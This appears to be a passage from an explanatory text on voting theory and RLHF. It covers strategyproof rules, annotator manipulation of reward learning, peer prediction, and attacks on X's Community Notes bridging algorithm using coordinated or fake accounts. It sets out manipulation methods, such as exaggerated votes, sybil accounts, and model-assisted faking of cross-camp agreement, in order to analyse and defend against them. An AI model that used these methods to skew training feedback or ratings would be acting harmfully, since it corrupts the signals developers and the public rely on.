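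### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Replacing the Borda count with another rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved this for rules that take a complete ranking from each voter and choose a single winner without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, every such rule either sometimes lets a voter gain by submitting a false ranking or is a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, one fixed voter always gets his favourite among the options that can win.

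The theorem guarantees only that someone would have a reason to lie in some possible election, which need not be the five-voter example. If the rule in that example picked the Condorcet winner, B would win with honest votes, and R's two supporters could not change that because they already rank B last.

With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, since a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. Arena voting differs from this case because training pools the votes. A visitor sees only two answers, but his vote also affects the scores of answers he never saw.

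Randomness gives voting rules only limited protection against manipulation. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if a randomized rule is strategyproof and always picks the option every voter ranks first whenever there is one, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and picks that voter's favourite. Maximal lotteries, the rule behind Nash learning, also pick any unanimous favourite but are not random dictatorships, so they can reward lying.

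### Preferences along one line

The most useful way to make a rule resist manipulation is to assume that voters' preferences take a restricted form. Suppose voters are deciding only how long an answer should be, and each voter likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, for such preferences, taking the median of the ideal lengths is strategyproof.

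Suppose five voters want 100, 200, 300, 400 and 2,000 words. The mean is 600 and the median is 300. If the last voter claims to want 10,000 words, the mean rises to 2,200, close to the 2,000 he really wants, but the median stays at 300. The other four votes keep the median between 200 and 300 words whatever he claims. His honest vote already puts it at 300, and he can only move it by claiming to want less than 300, which takes it further from his ideal.

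Similarly, the voter who wants 100 words can only raise the median, which moves it further from what he wants. The voter who wants 300 words already has what he wants.

The median does not reflect how strongly people feel. If the fifth voter cannot use an answer shorter than 2,000 words while the others barely notice the difference, 300 is a poor choice, and no strategyproof rule based on the median will detect that. A developer would also need to ask voters what length they want. A vote for the longer of two answers shows at most that the voter prefers that length to the other one, and the two answers usually differ in many other ways.

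### What honesty costs in RLHF

Real answers vary in many qualities at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care about the trained model's behaviour and vote to influence it. Each annotator judges a fixed set of pairs of answers. Their true reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features of the text, but they may vote as if their weights were different.

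In the paper's simplest example, restated here with named features, one annotator cares only about precision and the other only about humour. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of precision and no humour. A developer who maximises the sum of the two rewards should choose A, which is worth 0.5 to each annotator and 1 in total, while B is worth 0.75 in total. But if the first annotator votes as if he disliked humour as much as he likes precision, A appears to be worth nothing to him. The apparent totals are then 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the developer chooses B, and the annotator who lied gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

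The same lie defeats a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator, because under A the liar appears to be badly off. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that neither this method nor one based on total reward is strategyproof, although both are designed for annotators with differing preferences.

In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can do almost unlimited damage. He picks an answer that is nearly worthless to everyone, including himself, but slightly better for him than the alternative. To make it win, he claims to care intensely about an irrelevant feature that only this answer has. In the paper's construction, his false preference is as strong as the method allows, while each honest annotator's preference weakens as the number of annotators grows. A crowd with strong honest preferences would be harder to overrule.

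With k annotators and no restrictions on their preferences, every strategyproof method delivers, in the worst case, only 1/k of the best achievable total reward. The proof turns an election into a training problem and applies Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem. Suppose the method is a dictatorship that always picks the favourite answer of one of ten annotators. That answer is worth 1 to him and nothing to the others, while his second choice is worth almost 1 to all ten. The method delivers a total of 1, although his second choice would have delivered nearly 10, and more data would not help.

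### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore restrict the problem and propose a method based on medians. The developer first fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each annotator's votes, which gives an estimated weight for every feature and a margin of error. It then takes each feature's median weight across annotators. Because the estimates are uncertain, the medians could fall anywhere within a range, and the developer trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians in that range.

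The method requires that the model can set each feature independently, so that adding humour never forces it to give up precision. If the developer also knew the weights exactly, the best model would maximise every feature with a positive median weight and minimise every feature with a negative one. In effect, annotators would hold a separate majority vote on each feature between "more" and "less", and they gain nothing by lying when a vote has only two options.

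When the weights are estimated, annotators still have a small incentive to lie, because an estimation error can flip the sign of a median. The most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons he judges, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This limit also depends on how well his comparisons cover everything the model might do. Ordinary guarantees need good coverage only of what the best model would do, but broader coverage is needed here because a false vote could push the model toward any behavior.

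The upper bound on the trained model's shortfall has two terms. One shrinks as annotators are added, and the other grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of pairs each one judges. If the number of annotators doubles, each must judge four times as many pairs to keep the second term constant, which takes eight times as many votes in total.

The first part also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the crowd grows. This is true when preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not in general. In the Pell Grant example, the extra information helps users on average but is a slight nuisance to the median user, so the method would leave it out no matter how many people vote.

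The paper's results are theoretical. They suit a paid workforce much better than an arena, because the average arena user casts too few votes for a developer to estimate how much weight that user gives to even a few features.

### When ordinary RLHF is nearly strategyproof

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) is more encouraging about the standard method. It proves that a model trained on everyone's pooled votes gives each person the same average benefit as a lottery that draws one annotator at random for each prompt and gives the answer that annotator would choose. The proof assumes a choice between two answers to each prompt, weighted sums of features, and the same mix of prompts in training and in use.

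If annotators always click the answer they like better, this lottery is strategyproof, because a false vote only makes the model more likely to give an answer the voter likes less. If every annotator also has the same share of the votes on every prompt, the lottery is a random dictatorship.

Wojtowicz and colleagues explain strategyproof rules in general in terms of menus. For each voter, the other people's votes determine a menu of possible models, and the rule gives him his favourite from it. His own vote can't enlarge the menu. In the length example, the menu is the range of 200 to 300 words.

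Real annotators are less decisive, so they can exaggerate their preferences. Suppose an annotator slightly prefers answer A to B and would click it 64% of the time. If he always clicks A instead, his contribution to A's share of the outputs rises from 64% to 100%. Among 1,000 equally active annotators, this adds only about 0.036 percentage points to A's share. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that claiming a stronger preference always helps the annotator a little more, so no level of exaggeration is optimal.

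The difference between the trained model and the random dictatorship falls exponentially as annotators become more decisive. If every annotator scores one answer in each pair at least 2 higher than the other, the factor that limits this difference is 0.14. With a gap of at least 5, the factor is below 0.01.

This result fits with that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose annotators can misstate the strength of their preferences as well as the direction. It seems to conflict with the case of the five voters, who were perfectly decisive and still gained by lying. The results differ because of how far training amplifies the votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model gives each answer as often as the fitted reward predicts that people would choose it, which corresponds to a penalty of β = 1 and equal starting odds. RLHF is closest to strategyproof at this setting, but developers seldom use it.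 They usually set a much weaker penalty, and the trained model then nearly always gives the answer with the highest score, so a lie about R and G can decide whether that answer is R or B.

In the worst case, the random dictatorship delivers almost none of the achievable welfare, because it follows a large majority's faint preference over a small group's strong one. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and language-model answers. They represented the 2,387 annotators in the language-model data with only 15 features, and if people care about something those features omit, the guarantees don't cover it. Under both the random dictatorship and ordinary pooled training, some of these annotators also did worse than they would have if the model had chosen at random.

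### Paying people to be honest

Economists often use payments to make honesty worthwhile. In one approach, voters whose votes change the result pay for the loss this causes everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications, and a website that depends on unpaid visitors could hardly charge them for voting.

Peer prediction pays voters instead, without needing an answer key. In a simple version, two people judge the same pair of answers and are both paid if they agree. They could earn this reward without reading by always choosing the answer on the left, so better versions subtract the rate at which their votes match across different pairs. If both always choose left, their votes match 100% of the time on the same pair and across different pairs, so they earn nothing. The Bayesian truth serum, a related scheme, also asks people to predict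 how others will vote and rewards answers that are more common than the crowd predicted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews both methods and other payment schemes for human feedback.

These schemes work poorly with anonymous voters. Most pairs on an arena get a single vote, so there is no other vote to compare it with. A few cents per honest vote won't deter someone who has bet thousands of dollars on a leaderboard. Someone with two accounts can cast matching votes and collect both rewards. Even simple prizes for activity attracted dishonest voters to the Basque arena.

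*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on annotator incentives typically assumes contracted professionals. It proposes filtering and weighting unvetted users' votes by a quality signal based on known differences in performance between models. This should help identify careless users, but a manipulator could pass by voting honestly wherever one model is clearly better and saving false votes for the pairs that matter to them.

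### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Bridging rules give credit for agreement between people who usually disagree, so a thousand votes from one camp may count for less than a hundred spread across both. They are designed to make organised support less effective rather than to be strategyproof.

The largest test of the idea is Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter, as the company was then called, described the algorithm in 2022. Meta now uses it too, and TikTok and Google run similar systems. The algorithm predicts each rating with the formula

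rating = general mean + rater leniency + note quality + rater viewpoint × note viewpoint.

The software estimates all these numbers together from the ratings, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors and a penalty on large values. Nobody labels the raters as left or right, but two groups that regularly disagree about the same notes end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. X displays a note only if its quality is above 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a second condition, that the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

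The table works through two invented notes. The general mean is 0.2, all raters have average leniency, and the two camps have viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5. The table leaves out the penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from camp + | 1.0 (900 raters) | 0.9 (500 raters) |
| Average rating from camp − | 0.0 (100 raters) | 0.7 (500 raters) |
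| Average of all ratings | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Estimated viewpoint | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Estimated quality | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Displayed | No | Yes |

A plain average would rank the partisan note higher. The formula attributes that note's support to the match between its viewpoint and the raters', so another 9,000 votes from the same camp would leave its quality score at 0.3.

The Bradley–Terry reward has no viewpoint term, so it would count all those votes as evidence of quality. A developer could add such a term and train a model on estimated quality alone, but the software can estimate a rater's viewpoint only if that person has rated many items that others also rated. X had collected 126.9 million ratings on 1.85 million notes by January 2025, about 69 per note, while most pairs on an arena get one vote.

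Bridging also leaves many questions undecided. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X had rated 7.9% of its notes helpful and 4.0% unhelpful, while the other 88.1% needed more ratings. Bridging measures agreement between opponents rather than accuracy, so if both camps share a misconception or are impressed by longer answers, the formula counts that as quality.

### Training AI writers on community ratings

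In a 2025 proposal, Li and colleagues, several of whom worked on Community Notes, suggested that language models write notes alongside people. Human raters would still decide which notes to display. Developers could also train the models on those ratings, a method Li and colleagues call reinforcement learning from community feedback.

The reward would be support from people with different viewpoints, so a model should gain little by flattering one side. It could still learn to write inoffensive notes that add little information. The developers would probably also need a reward model, because human ratings arrive slowly. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before X publishes a helpful note.

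Selvam and colleagues have built something close to such a reward model. It uses only a note's text to predict the quality and viewpoint that the algorithm will assign to the note. But they used it to show how an attacker could fake agreement between opponents.

### How well bridging holds up

Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew how helpful each note really was. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. Because real raters see only a small fraction of the notes, the researchers also simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, with ratings distributed as they are on X. The algorithm then consistently withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes, even though every rater was honest. When the notes were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those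 it published were unhelpful.

When about 12% of raters dishonestly marked down every note they thought worth publishing, even without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The algorithm filters out people whose ratings often conflict with its final decisions, which works well while such people are rare. Above roughly 12%, dishonest raters start to determine those decisions, and the filter no longer detects them. If dishonest raters target only notes with a particular viewpoint, Truong and colleagues estimate that they can suppress those notes by making up 5–20% of raters.

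The simulation defines helpfulness with the same formula the algorithm uses, so it doesn't test whether published notes are factually correct. It also leaves out some of X's other defences. The results for uncoordinated dishonest raters come from one simulated dataset for each setting, so 12% is a rough figure.

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite goal, getting a poor note published. Their attacker first makes each account look like a member of one camp. He uses the text-reading model to predict how a member would rate existing notes, and rates them that way. All the accounts then rate the target note as helpful, which the algorithm counts as agreement between opponents. In a simulation on X's public data, 100 accounts rated 100 notes each. The intended viewpoints ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and the resulting ones from −0.4 to 0.4.

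Fewer than 10 added ratings were enough to push the quality score above 0.40 for up to 10.7% of the notes studied that had at least 10 ratings and a score below the median.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's quality score. Leaving aside leniency and the penalty, the formula fits a straight line to the note's ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The quality score is the line's height at zero, the neutral viewpoint. Suppose two raters with viewpoints of −0.1 and −0.2 each give a note 0.5. The line is flat and predicts 0.5 for a neutral rater. If someone at −0.45 then rates the note 0, the line slopes upward because the ratings now tend to rise with viewpoint. It predicts about 0.72 for a neutral rater, though no rater has given the note more than 0.5.

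The attack targets only the core formula, while the live system also checks for groups of accounts that rate together and gathers more ratings before confirming some decisions. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system in detail but also have a stake in how the results look. They report that X has deployed countermeasures. Outsiders can check the core result because X publishes the ratings and the code.

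### One person with many accounts

The theorems about strategyproof rules assume a fixed list of voters who each vote once. A rule under which no single voter can gain by lying may still be manipulated by one person with a thousand accounts.

In the length example, the voter who wants 2,000 words gains nothing by claiming 10,000. But if he opens four more accounts and votes for 2,000 with all of them, he casts five of the nine votes and the median becomes 2,000. Taking the median for each feature is also vulnerable to fake accounts. If 1,000 annotators split 600 to 400 over whether answers should contain more humour, 201 fake accounts would reverse the result. Under a random dictatorship, someone who adds 1,000 accounts to 1,000 honest voters controls half of the draws on average.

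Voting theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting additional votes under other names. Vincent Conitzer showed in 2008 that if such a rule also treats all options alike and never leaves anyone worse off for voting, it must either pick an option at random or draw two at random and choose the one that every voter prefers. If even one voter in a million disagrees with the rest about those two, the rule tosses a coin between them.

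Conitzer's result assumes that creating extra accounts takes no effort. Bridging makes it harder, because each account needs a believable history. If nine accounts are enough to publish a note and each needs 100 earlier ratings, the attacker has to cast 900 ratings before he starts. That is a lot of work by hand but little for a program, and he can reuse the accounts.

A developer who wants the guarantees of a strategyproof rule has to know that each vote comes from a different person. Collective Constitutional AI used a fixed panel that its organisers chose in advance, so nobody could join repeatedly. A public vote is open to anyone, so it lacks this protection.
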